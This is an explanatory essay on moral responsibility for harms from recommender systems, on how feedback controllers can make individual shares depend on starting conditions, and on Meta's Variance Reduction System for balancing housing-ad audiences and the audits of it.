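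The test therefore implies, unexpectedly, that the operator does not control the most general result, that somebody comes to harm, because this happens under every workable choice. The obstacle to holding the operator responsible for Ana's harm is that it didn't know she would be harmed, and Fischer and Ravizza treat ignorance separately from control. If responsibility requires knowing who will be harmed, the operator is rarely responsible for Ana's harm. It often is responsible if it only needs to know that about 1,000 people will be harmed and that anyone could be among them. In their sketch of the theory, Fischer and Ravizza do not choose between these standards.

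Van Inwagen's principle and the test lead to different conclusions about a common excuse, "If we had not shown her the video, someone else would have." Suppose a friend was about to send Ana the same video and held back only because Ana had already seen it. Under van Inwagen's principle, the operator is not responsible for the fact that Ana saw the video, because she would have seen it anyway. Under the test, the excuse fails because the friend's message is a new triggering event and so doesn't count. If the friend had actually sent the video before the operator showed it to Ana, the message would stay in place under the test, and the operator would be closer to Joan's position.

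This also limits what an ordinary experiment can show about responsibility. If a company hides a video from half its users and many of them find it elsewhere, the measured effect on harm may be close to zero. That measurement includes the alternative routes that Fischer and Ravizza leave out. It is the right one for deciding whether hiding the video helps people, but it does not establish whether the company was responsible for harm to the users who were shown the video.

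### Objections and replies

Defenders of van Inwagen can say that "Assassin" seems convincing because of a confusion. Sam is clearly responsible for his act and for the particular way the mayor died, so readers may assume that he is also responsible for the more general fact that the mayor died. On this view, the counterexample works only for consequence-particulars and does not refute the principle about states of affairs.

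Fischer answers with a case called "Joint Assassins". In the version from Fischer and Ravizza, Charlie and Betty each want to kill the president, and neither knows about the other. Both shoot her in the head at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill her. In his later version, Fischer adds that neither assassin could have stopped the other. If responsibility for a state of affairs requires the power to prevent it, neither Charlie nor Betty is responsible for the fact that the president died. Nobody is then responsible for it, although two people murdered her, which Fischer finds highly implausible. He adds that if an assassin is responsible when there are two causes, Sam should be responsible when there is only one.

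The argument is good but, as Fischer admits, not decisive. Someone committed to van Inwagen's principle could accept that nobody is responsible for the fact that the mayor died, as long as both assassins are responsible for murder. Fischer also tries to explain why the principle is attractive. He distinguishes the fact that the mayor died from the fact that the mayor had to die, which is true because Jack would have made sure of it if Sam had wavered. Sam is not responsible for the second fact, and Fischer thinks people easily confuse it with the first. He concedes that the distinction is delicate.

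Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, gives a newer argument that does not rely on his older principles. Henry has promised to feed van Inwagen's cat, but he accepts an invitation to spend a week with the President at Camp David and leaves the cat to fend for itself. A neurosurgeon named Nellie was ready to change his mind if he had decided to stay, but she never had to. Van Inwagen argues that if a state of affairs is someone's fault, that person should have acted differently. If Henry should have stayed, "You should stay" would have been the right advice. But advice to do something is right only if the person is able to do it, and Henry was not able to stay because Nellie would have stopped him.

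A defender of Fischer and Ravizza can reply that advice is about the options someone still has, while blame is about how someone actually decided. Henry preferred Camp David to the cat, and Nellie had no part in that. The argument's conclusion is also weaker than the older principles, since it requires only that a person at fault for something was able to act differently at some point, perhaps long before. Van Inwagen describes an ambulance driver who goes to the wrong address because he has taken methamphetamine and can't remember the right one. By then he could not have gone to the right address, but he had taken the drug voluntarily. Similarly, an operator that cannot find a harmful video in time may have chosen years earlier not to build the tools for it.

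A more radical view is that people are responsible only for consequence-particulars and never for states of affairs. Fischer's reply about the two assassins applies here too, since on this view nobody would be responsible for the fact that the president died. Van Inwagen does not hold the view either. His 2025 paper says that people usually call a state of affairs someone's fault, such as his cat's being dead. If an operator kept the old setting when the safer one was ready, the most obvious complaint is that about 500 more people came to harm than necessary. The view would make this complaint impossible to state, because it concerns the number of harms, and there may be no way to say which of the 1,000 were unnecessary.

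Fischer and Ravizza's test has more difficulty with results that several agents produce together. Applied directly, it implies that neither assassin is responsible. Betty actually fired, so the president would have died even if Charlie had not, and the same is true with their roles reversed. Fischer and Ravizza respond in a footnote that they designed the test for individual responsibility. They suggest that in joint cases it may be necessary to "bracket" the other cause, leaving it out even though it actually operated. Without Betty's shot, the president's survival depends on Charlie, so he meets the test for responsibility, and so does Betty by the same reasoning.

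Bracketing works here because each bullet was enough on its own. Suppose instead that three services each show Ana two distressing videos in one evening, and any four such videos would make her ill. If the first service had shown her none, the other two would still have made her ill. If we bracket both of the others, the first service's two videos are not enough. The first service passes the test only if we bracket exactly one of the others, and Fischer and Ravizza give no reason for choosing that number. They call the issues in joint cases complex and do not pursue them fully.

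## Ten agents sharing a limited resource

The operator of the million-user service chose a setting and then left it alone. Many operators instead use what engineers call feedback, repeatedly measuring a total and adjusting the setting each time, as Meta does to balance who sees housing advertisements. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues, 2018) showed that feedback can hold a total on target while each individual's share depends on how the system happened to start.

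In the model, an operator repeatedly divides a limited resource, such as electricity or road space, among agents, which may be people or machines. At each step k, the operator broadcasts a single number, written π(k), which might be a price. Each agent responds at random, with probabilities that depend on this signal, and the agents do not communicate with one another. The operator receives only their total use, usually smoothed by a filter, and chooses the next signal based on it.

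One example is a fleet of hybrid cars. A city measures its pollution and broadcasts a price, and each car switches to electric mode with a probability that depends on the price. *On Classical Control and Smart Cities*, a companion paper by Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018), discusses heating and air-conditioning systems that a power company may interrupt. Suppose Ana owns one of the air conditioners. The company needs total demand to stay near a certain level, whereas Ana wants to know how often her own machine will be switched off.

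### A goal for the total and a goal for each agent

Write yᵢ(k) for what agent i uses at step k, y(k) for the total, and r for the amount available. The first goal, feasibility, is that y(k) ≤ r at every step, with probability 1. The second goal, predictability, is that each agent's average use settles at some constant r̄ᵢ:

[yᵢ(0) + yᵢ(1) + … + yᵢ(k)] / (k + 1) → r̄ᵢ as k grows

The constant must be the same whatever the starting conditions, including those inside the operator's own software. Fioravanti and colleagues argue that without such a constant, the operator cannot promise Ana a level of service in a contract. Shares can be predictable without being equal, as when Ana always ends up with 90 per cent of what she asks for and Ben with 10 per cent. Fairness, which the paper treats as an optional further goal, requires all the constants to be equal.

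The mathematical property behind predictability is unique ergodicity. A system has it if it settles into the same long-run statistical pattern from every starting point. *Predictability and Fairness in Social Sensing* (Ghosh, Mareček and colleagues, 2020) presents a scheme in which parked cars share the work of searching for a missing person. According to the paper, the practical benefits of unique ergodicity are that starting conditions stop mattering in the long run and engineers can trust their simulations.

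### A controller that adds up its errors

The controller is the rule that turns errors into the next signal. The error is e(k) = r − ŷ(k), where r is the target and ŷ(k) is the smoothed total. A controller with integral action keeps a running sum of all past errors, without discounting old ones. If the total stays below the target, the sum keeps growing and the signal keeps moving. Once the error averages zero, the signal stops drifting, at whatever level it has reached. Integral action is therefore very good at removing a persistent error. Engineers use it widely, usually in a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which also responds to the current error.

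The PI controller in the ten-agent simulation follows the rule

π(k) = π(k−1) + 0.1 × [e(k) + 4e(k−1)].

If the total falls one unit short for a single step, the signal ends up 0.5 higher and stays there until a later error moves it.

A lag controller follows nearly the same rule, but its memory leaks:

π(k) = 0.99π(k−1) + 0.1 × [e(k) + 4.01e(k−1)].

It loses 1 per cent of the old signal at each step, so half of any starting value is gone after about 69 steps. The drawback of this leak is that the signal would decay to zero without any error, so only a continuing error can hold it at any other value.

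### Why the start can matter for ever

The main negative result in the paper applies under five conditions.

1. There is a fixed number of agents, and each has only finitely many possible states, such as on and off.
2. The filter averages a fixed number of recent totals.
3. The controller is linear, and part of its memory neither fades nor grows. Integral action meets this condition, and so does a memory that cycles through a fixed number of positions.
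4. Each agent's chances vary continuously with the signal.
5. The possible errors, and everything obtainable by adding and subtracting them, lie a minimum distance apart. This holds whenever the target, the agents' states and the filter's weights are all fractions, as they are in an ordinary digital computer.

The closed loop, in which the controller, agents and filter act on each other in a circle, then cannot be uniquely ergodic, but the controller may still regulate the total well.

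The proof tracks how the controller's memory changes. In the simulation, each of the ten agents is either on or off, and the filter averages the last two totals, so every error is a multiple of one half. If the memory is a running sum of these errors, it can change only by multiples of one half. A sum that starts at 50 can reach 49 or 50.5, while one that starts at 50.2 can reach 49.2 or 50.7, so the two always stay at least 0.2 apart.

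Hairer, Mattingly and Scheutzow proved that two long-run patterns are the same only if the random choices in two copies of the system can be linked so that the gap between the copies shrinks to zero with probability 1. The ladders make this impossible, so different starts lead to different long-run patterns.

The theorem implies that some long-run average depends on the starting conditions, but this could be an average of the controller's memory rather than of any agent's use of the resource. If all ten agents respond to the signal in the same way, they are equally likely to use the resource at every step. So if the total averages five, each agent uses it half the time, whatever the starting conditions. The theorem still applies, but each agent's share is predictable. To show that starting conditions can affect an agent's share, Fioravanti and colleagues needed agents that respond differently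 from one another.

### The simulation

In the paper's example, each of ten agents either uses the resource or doesn't, and the target is for five to use it. Agents 1 to 5 become much more likely to use it when the signal passes 5, while agents 6 to 10 become much less likely to use it when the signal passes 1. Both changes are almost complete within 0.05 of the threshold. The paper's formulas give the following chances.

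| Signal | Agents 1 to 5, each | Agents 6 to 10, each | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 | 2% | 98% | 5 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 2% | 3% | 0.25 |
| Well above 5 | 97% | 3% | 5 |

A very high signal and a very low one produce the same expected total, but from opposite groups of agents. A controller that receives only the total can hardly tell the two cases apart.

Fioravanti and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of this system with each controller, and compared starting states of 50 and −50 in the controller's memory. Agents 1 to 5 always held the resource at the start. The PI controller kept the average total at the target, but agent 1's average use depended completely on the controller's starting state, even after 1,000 steps. According to the formulas, agent 1 uses the resource 97 per cent of the time if the signal stays high and 2 per cent if it stays low. If Ana's air conditioner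 were agent 1, it would run almost constantly or almost never, depending on a number in the company's software that she could not see and the company might never have thought about.

With the lag controller, the signal and agent 1's average use converged to the same values from both starting states, but the total settled slightly off target. The formulas suggest a total of about 4.9 instead of 5, because the signal stays near 5 only if a small shortfall continues. They also suggest that agents 1 to 5 each use the resource about 95 per cent of the time and the others about 3 per cent. The shares are therefore predictable but very unequal. Agent 6 would have used the resource far more often with the PI controller and a starting state of −50.

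Even the PI controller does not achieve feasibility as the paper defines it. The average is right, but when the signal is high, more than five agents are active in about one step in eight.

The ladders only partly explain why the starts of 50 and −50 led to such different results. These starts are a whole number of half-units apart, so a running sum of the errors could in principle get from one to the other. In practice it does not, because the expected error is zero when the signal is well above 5 or well below 1, so the signal has no tendency to return from either region. It wanders at random, and when it is low it typically moves by about 7 units in 1,000 steps, too little to get from −50 to 1.

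Over a much longer run, the signal would rise past 5 and agents 1 to 5 would take over, because hardly any agent uses the resource when the signal is between 1 and 5, and the resulting large errors would push it up. After that, it would very rarely return. If the signal started near −50, the change would typically take more than 100,000 steps, which is over eleven years at one step an hour, so an average that eventually settles would be little help to Ana. The simulation therefore shows that the starting point matters for a very long time, though in this example probably not forever.

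### What an exact total costs

A simpler case in the companion paper has two agents and a resource that only one of them should hold. At each step, each agent switches between holding and not holding it with a probability equal to half the size of the error. If both agents hold the resource, or neither does, the error is one unit and each switches with probability ½. Once exactly one agent holds it, the error is zero and neither switches again. The total stays exactly right, but the same agent keeps the whole resource. For example, if Ana holds it at the start and Ben does not, she keeps it permanently.

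This controller loses predictability even though it has no running sum, so integral action is not the only cause. Here, the cause is that no agent can switch once the total is correct. If each agent still had a 1 per cent chance of switching when the total was right, each would hold the resource half the time in the long run, from any starting state, but the total would be wrong in about 4 per cent of steps.

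Fioravanti and colleagues use a condition of this kind in their positive results. For agents that choose among finitely many actions, the closed loop is uniquely ergodic if the controller and filter are stable (the effects of past inputs fade), every possible response keeps at least some minimum probability, and the agents can move between all combinations of states without getting locked into a fixed cycle. Ten agents who can each turn on or off at any step meet this last requirement.

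The results do not show that an exact total always makes individual shares unpredictable. With ten identical agents, the PI controller delivered both an exact average and equal shares. An operator that could use overrides could also achieve both by serving agents 1 to 5 on odd steps and agents 6 to 10 on even ones, so that the total is always five and each agent is served half the time. The conflict arises when the operator can only broadcast one signal to everyone, receives only the total, and serves agents that respond to the signal differently.

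The operator could also have chosen the starting value. A power company that knew how the air conditioners respond could start its controller at 50 to favour agents 1 to 5, or at −50 to favour the others. Even if nobody at the company realised it, the company was able, in the objective sense of "can", to decide which group got the electricity. But it would need an override to favour agent 1 over agent 2, because the two respond identically to any signal.

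### Power grids, loans and people who change

These results matter most directly for electricity, because controllers with integral action are traditional there. *Predictability and Fairness in Load Aggregation and Operations of Virtual Power Plants* (Mareček, Roubalík and colleagues, 2021) studies companies that coordinate many batteries, solar panels and appliances as if they were one power station. The paper shows that the usual PI controllers cannot guarantee predictable treatment of the participants. It also proves that suitable controllers, in which the effect of different starting states dies away, can guarantee it even when the model includes the non-linear power losses of a real grid.

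Difonzo, Roubalík and Marecek (2023) report in *Predictability and Fairness in Load Aggregation with Deadband* that giving the PI controller a deadband, a range of small errors that it ignores, still does not guarantee that predictable averages exist. Kungurtsev, Marecek and colleagues (2022), in *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles in the Presence of Non-linear Filters*, extend the positive results to non-linear controllers and filters, but under conditions they describe as relatively strong.

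The same ideas apply to decisions about people. In *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) distinguish equal treatment, which concerns a single round of decisions, from equal impact, which concerns the long run. Equal impact requires each person's average outcome to settle at a value that does not depend on initial conditions and is the same for everyone, or for everyone in a class such as an income group.

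Equal treatment can conflict with equal access to credit over time. Suppose a lender offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted and nothing to anyone else. Everyone faces the same rule, but people with low incomes may default more often on such a large loan and then lose access to credit. A limit of three times salary treats people differently by income, but it may let those with low incomes repay and build a credit history.

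To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues simulated mortgage lending to 1,000 American households from 2002 to 2020, and repeated the simulation five times with new households. For the first two years, the lender approved everyone. After that, it retrained a scoring model each year on whether a household's income was at least $15,000 and how often the household had defaulted. Unlike the operator with ten agents, this lender saw individual records. Average default rates fell towards a similar level across households and across the three racial groups in the simulation.

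The result is weaker evidence of equal impact than it looks. Nineteen yearly steps cannot establish a long-run limit. Default rates were also likely to be similar from the beginning, because the simulation redrew each household's income every year, so no household was permanently poor, and its formulas gave a household on $20,000 about a 98 per cent chance of repaying. Default rates also exclude households that are refused a mortgage. In the paper's sample scorecard, a household with an income of $15,000 or less scores at most zero, whatever its record, and approval requires 0.4. Default rates could therefore converge while such households got no loans.

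Engineers can now test some systems for dependence on their starting state before using them. Free software presented in *humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) simulates a closed loop from different states and estimates whether the gap between them shrinks on average at each step. An average shrinkage factor below 1 is enough for unique ergodicity. A perfect running sum keeps the gap in the controller's memory the same size, whereas the lag controller's leak multiplies it by 0.99. Nazarov and colleagues say the software's main limitation is that the average shrinkage factor is hard to estimate for large systems. One of their worked examples has two groups of 20 agents, far fewer than the million users a service might have.

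All these guarantees also depend on assumptions about how people behave. The ten agents react to the signal by fixed formulas, and none of them learns, leaves or copies another. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) criticises research on long-term fairness for assuming that populations evolve by fixed rules whatever the decision-maker does. The criticism fits the mortgage simulation well, because a refusal there has no effect on a household's later income. When decisions do change people, a fairness rule can help the groups it is meant to protect, harm them or make no difference, depending on how the population responds, according to research surveyed in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026).

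## Balancing who sees housing advertisements at Meta

In January 2023, Meta began using feedback to control who sees housing advertisements in the United States. Its Variance Reduction System repeatedly measures the share of an advertisement's showings that go to men and women and to different racial groups. It then raises or lowers the bids that help determine who sees the advertisement next. Meta built the system to settle a lawsuit, so outsiders know more about its targets and results than about those of most ranking software.

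The dispute began in 2018 with a complaint from the Department of Housing and Urban Development, and the government filed its lawsuit in June 2022. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, this was the first case in which the United States challenged algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and in its advertising. The government objected to three practices. Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude users by characteristics that the act protects, such as race and sex. It offered a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, based partly on those characteristics. Meta's algorithms also relied partly on these characteristics to determine which of the targeted users received an advertisement.

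Meta could end the first two practices by taking options away from advertisers, but the third was harder to fix. A landlord may aim an advertisement at everyone in a city, and the delivery software may still show it mostly to white users because it predicts that they are more likely to click, even if nobody at Meta or the landlord's firm intends this.

Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to settle. It paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's web page *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) also required Meta to develop a system that would make the audience that sees a housing advertisement more like the audience eligible to see it. The two sides had until the end of 2022 to agree on numbers for how closely the audiences had to match, or the whole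 agreement would lapse. After a short extension, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the judge on 9 January that they had agreed, which extended the court's oversight to 27 June 2026.

### What counts as balanced

The system counts impressions. An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one user, so a person who sees the same advertisement three times accounts for three impressions. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the two ratios that the system compares.

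The eligible ratio is the baseline. The eligible audience consists of all users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's services in the last 30 days. For a group g, such as women,

eligible ratio = (impressions of all advertisements shown to eligible users in g) / (impressions of all advertisements shown to all eligible users),

with both counts covering the last 30 days. The delivery ratio describes the advertisement itself:

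delivery ratio = (this advertisement's impressions shown to users in g) / (all of this advertisement's impressions).

The baseline gives more weight to people who see more advertisements. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are eligible to see an advertisement for a flat. Over the last month, each man saw 300 advertisements and each woman saw 200. The men account for 30,000 of the 50,000 impressions, so their eligible ratio is 0.6. A perfectly balanced advertisement would therefore go to men 60 per cent of the time, although half of the eligible people are women.

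The system then combines the differences between the two ratios into one number:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

where the sum covers every group. This has nothing to do with variance in the usual statistical sense, the square of the standard deviation. It is the smallest fraction of impressions that would have to go to a different group for the two ratios to match. If the eligible ratio is 0.5 for each sex, but men receive 40 per cent of the impressions and women 60 per cent, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 per cent.

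For race, the system uses four groups. Suppose an advertisement has the following ratios.

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Delivery ratio | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.20, so the variance is again 10 per cent. If the advertisement had 1,000 impressions, 100 of those that went to white users would have to go to Black and Hispanic users instead.

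### From a noisy measurement to a bid

Meta takes each user's sex from their profile but does not ask about race. It estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, using census statistics to calculate the probability that a person belongs to each group. If the probability for one group is above 50 per cent, Meta counts the person as a member of that group.

While an advertisement runs, the system measures its variance at intervals. To protect privacy, Meta adds random noise to the count for each group after every k impressions, and the system calculates variance only from these noisy counts. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta's documentation does not give the value of k or the strength of the privacy protection.

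The system acts on these measurements through the auction that Meta holds whenever it has space to show someone an advertisement. Each competing advertisement receives a score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Advertisers usually set only a budget and leave the bidding to Meta. The Variance Reduction System applies a multiplier to the bid. Suppose the advertisement for the flat has a bid of 4 for Ana, an action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 0.09, and it loses to an advertisement for shoes with a value of 0.11. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.5, the total value rises to 0.13 and Ana sees the advertisement for the flat.

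A machine learning model adjusts the bid up or down. It receives the latest measurement of variance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the potential viewer. It does not receive that person's race or sex. Engineers trained it on past data to predict which adjustment is most likely to reduce the variance.

The adjustments are still statistically related to race and sex, even though neither is an input. If they were unrelated to race, they would affect every racial group alike and could not correct an imbalance. The embedding must therefore contain information correlated with group membership, such as patterns of activity more common among women. The system may raise a bid for Ana because her embedding resembles those of other people whose views of the ad would improve the balance, without anyone at Meta knowing or choosing this.

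The multiplier also lets Meta raise the bid for one user and lower it for the next, whereas the operator in the ten-agent model had to send everyone the same signal. Meta can therefore influence each group's share of the audience. It still does not determine which members of a group see the advertisement, because that also depends on who opens Instagram or Facebook that day and what other advertisers bid.

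### The targets and the outside reviewer

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is at or below a threshold. It does not require every advertisement to be balanced. The targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed the same until the end of the agreement. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked Meta's reports every four months. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) gives the following results from January to April 2023 for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions.

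| | Target for April 2023 | Coverage achieved | Target from December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for all advertisements with at least 300 impressions. The lower targets make sense because a feedback system has fewer chances to measure and correct a short campaign.

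Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the coverage from Meta's figures and got the same percentages. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse received only totals for each advertisement and could not trace them to individual users. It also ran no test advertisements.

To check the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented about 10,000 people with realistic surnames and ZIP codes, and randomly assigned them views of made-up housing advertisements. Meta ran this data through its process 30 times, with fresh privacy noise each time, and Guidehouse ran it without noise. The average variance was 6.7 per cent with the noise and 5.0 per cent without it. At the 5 per cent threshold, coverage was 32.9 per cent with the noise and 54.2 per cent without it. For one of the advertisements, the measured variance ranged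 from 2.9 to 26.3 per cent over the 30 runs, although every run used the same data.

Meta explained that the noise tends to make its results look worse. This is plausible because variance adds up absolute differences, so if an advertisement is almost perfectly balanced, an error in either direction looks like an imbalance. On average, the noise therefore probably makes the targets harder to meet, but it may also make the measured variance of a single advertisement far from the true one.

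The method of estimating race had an even larger effect. When Guidehouse raised the probability required to assign a person to a group from 50 to 60 per cent, the average variance without noise rose from 5.0 to 9.3 per cent. Coverage fell from 54.2 to 12.9 per cent at the 5 per cent threshold, and from 96.0 to 59.5 per cent at the 10 per cent threshold. Only the rule for counting people had changed, since the same imaginary people had seen the same advertisements. Guidehouse considered Meta's choice of 50 per cent reasonable because it matched common practice, but a company that reliably meets a target under one rule might miss it badly under another.

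Later reviews followed the same general method. One from Guidehouse added a check on how Meta samples the eligible audience and again verified compliance. By the end of 2024, the firm had issued five reports.

All these reports were about whether Meta met its targets. Meeting a target does not prove that the system was responsible, because some advertisements would have been balanced without it. To measure the system's effect, someone has to run the same advertisement with and without it.

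### The same advertisement with and without the system

Imana and colleagues did this as ordinary advertisers, without any help from Meta. Advertisers have to declare housing advertisements, and the researchers inferred from public statements that the declaration switches the system on. Leaving a real housing advertisement undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they chose advertisements for other things and declared one copy of each as housing.

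The six advertisements were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The researchers expected the hair product advertisement to reach mainly Black women and the golf advertisement mainly white men. They measured race and gender in separate experiments and repeated each one with three audiences, which made 36 pairs. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

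Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their advertisements, but it reports where those people are. The researchers therefore drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race. They took only Black voters from some areas of the state and only white voters from others, so they could tell a viewer's race from the viewer's location.

Without the system, the variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs. With the system, it was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. The variance by gender was already below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system, so much of the high coverage for sex in Meta's reports may not be due to the system.

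The audit's main weakness is that the researchers did not have access to the eligible ratios. They estimated these by averaging the delivery ratios of all the advertisements that ran with the system on, which gave 42 per cent Black and 58 per cent white, and 45 per cent men and 55 per cent women. This method assumes that the system works. If the system had steered every advertisement towards the same wrong ratio, the estimate would have been wrong too, and the advertisements would still have appeared balanced. The audit can therefore show that the system makes delivery more consistent, but it cannot independently confirm that delivery matches Meta's true baseline.

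Two other results make a large error less likely. The researchers uploaded equal numbers of people from each group, but Meta could match only some of them to accounts. Its estimates of the matched audience implied that 43 per cent were Black and 45 per cent were men, very close to the averages from delivery. But these are shares of people rather than impressions, and Meta gave the audience sizes only as ranges.

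The second result does not depend on the baseline. Without the system, 60 to 65 per cent of the hair product's impressions went to Black users, while with it 43 to 44 per cent did, across all three audiences. A change of that size, repeated three times, is good evidence that Meta can control the ratio. If the golf advertisement leaned towards white users as expected, the system can move the ratio in either direction.

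The audit also covered only two racial groups in one state, with small budgets and no real housing advertisements. The researchers showed the two copies to different audiences so that the copies would not compete for the same people, but competition from other advertisers may have differed between those audiences. They did not repeat the experiments with the Black and white areas swapped, because of the cost and because earlier research had found that swapping them made little difference.

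Meta has extended the system to employment and credit advertisements in the United States, apparently with weaker results. Its head of civil rights announced the extension in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, 55 to 60 per cent of impressions still went to Black users, and the variance stayed above 10 per cent. They tested only this one advertisement. The settlement's targets do not apply to jobs and credit, and Meta has published none for them. The company could evidently achieve a closer balance, since it did so when the same advertisement was labelled "housing".

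### Fewer people at a higher price

Averaged over all 36 pairs, reach (the number of different people who saw the advertisement at least once) was also 9.82 per cent lower with the system on, and the cost of reaching each person was 12.02 per cent higher. Both copies had the same budget, so the higher cost largely follows from the lower reach. The drop in reach alone would raise the cost per person by about 10.9 per cent, and the small remaining difference may come from how the researchers averaged their results. Most pairs followed this pattern, but not all, and the audit gives no margin of error for either average.

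One way to equalise two groups is to take something from the group that has more without giving anything to the other. Researchers call this levelling down. If an advertisement for a flat reaches 600 men and 400 women, showing it to only 400 men makes the numbers equal, but no more women learn about the flat.

In the three pairs of hair product experiments that measured race, the system caused the advertisement to reach 113, 268 and 221 fewer Black users. The advertisement reached 165 more white users in the first pair, 36 fewer in the second and 41 more in the third. Altogether, it reached 602 fewer Black users and only 170 more white users. In the three pairs that measured gender, it reached fewer women and fewer men every time, although two of the drops among men were very small. The advertisement therefore reached fewer people in both groups in four of the six pairs.

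Black users lost out here because the hair product advertisement had been shown disproportionately to them. If a housing advertisement had been shown disproportionately to white users, the system would presumably have reduced the number of white users reached. The concern is the same in either case, since the other group gains little if the system mostly removes impressions instead of moving them to that group. The settlement's targets don't cover the number of people reached, so Meta can meet them even when the system mostly removes impressions.

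### What a balanced ratio leaves open

Impressions are a natural unit for the system because each auction Meta holds for an ad space produces one. But the Fair Housing Act is meant to protect people, and a balance of impressions can be very different from a balance of people. In an extreme example from Imana and colleagues, an advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible ratio is 0.5 for each sex, the variance is zero and the advertisement counts as perfectly balanced.

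The researchers recommend measuring reach instead. This would rule out the example, but it would not prevent levelling down, because an advertisement can reach equal numbers of men and women by reaching fewer of both. To prevent this, they suggest also requiring that the system not reduce total impressions.

The thresholds also allow an advertisement to count towards the 10 per cent target while completely excluding a racial group. Suppose Black users have an eligible ratio of 0.10 and an advertisement never appears to them. If their share goes to the other groups, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or exactly 10 per cent, which is low enough to count. The advertisement fails the 5 per cent test, but the settlement allows 39 per cent of the larger advertisements to fail that test for race.

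Coverage also gives every advertisement equal weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. The settlement allows 19 per cent of advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions to exceed the 10 per cent threshold for variance by race, and does not specify which ones. Imana and colleagues did not have suitable figures for housing, so they estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political advertisements from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. A few very large advertisements accounted for most of these impressions. If Meta left out a random 19 per cent of advertisements, about 19 per cent of impressions would go uncorrected, but if it left out the largest 19 per cent, 78.9 per cent would. At the 5 per cent threshold, leaving out the largest 39 per cent would exempt 90.3 per cent of impressions.

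These percentages apply to housing only if its advertisements vary in size as much as political ones do, which the researchers consider consistent with data Meta has published. They say the settlement permits the selective exemption but do not claim that Meta has used it. Large campaigns might even be easier to balance, because they give the system more measurements. The researchers recommend separate targets for advertisements of different sizes, which would close the gap whether or not Meta uses the exemption.

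Meta can therefore have good control over the percentage of housing advertisements with a variance of up to 10 per cent, but much less over the percentage of Black users who hear about available homes. The second percentage is closer to what a person looking for a home cares about, but it is still an aggregate, so it could be the same whether or not Ana hears about a home.

### Splitting the budget instead

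The loss of reach could be an unavoidable result of balancing who sees an ad. To find out, Imana and colleagues tested a much simpler method. They split the $20 budget into four separate $5 campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 pairs.

In the vast majority of pairs, splitting the budget reached more people than Meta's system did in each of the four categories examined (Black, white, female and male users), and it cost less per person. This is good evidence that the higher cost comes at least partly from the way Meta designed the system.

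It is weaker evidence that splitting would satisfy the settlement, because the method controls how much money goes to each group, and the number of impressions that money buys depends on prices. If an impression for a white man costs twice as much as one for a Black woman, $5 buys half as many impressions for white men. The researchers caution that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and for this comparison they report reach and cost, not variance. An operator that had to meet the variance targets would still need to measure delivery and move money between the campaigns.

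Running separate campaigns also has practical problems. Four are manageable, but adding more racial groups and other characteristics would quickly multiply them. Many advertisers do not know the race of their audience, and the settlement prohibits Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe race. Meta would therefore have to split the budgets itself, using the same estimates of race that its current system requires. The researchers point out that Meta already divides budgets automatically for other purposes and that advertisers could understand this method more easily. Meta does not currently tell advertisers how its system changes their bids or costs.

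### After the court's oversight

The court's authority to enforce the settlement and Meta's duty to submit reports were due to end on 27 June 2026. The government had promised not to sue Meta over the same allegations while the agreement lasted. The end of that promise may give Meta a reason to keep the system running, since the Fair Housing Act still applies.

Whether Meta has done so is unclear. As of mid-July 2026, Austin's post about the system had not been updated since December 2023. On 30 August, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' online policies, recorded that Meta's help pages still included instructions for choosing a "Special Ad Category", the label Meta asks advertisers to use for housing and certain other kinds of advertisement. But the label also triggers restrictions on targeting, so its continued use does not prove that the Variance Reduction System still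 adjusts bids.

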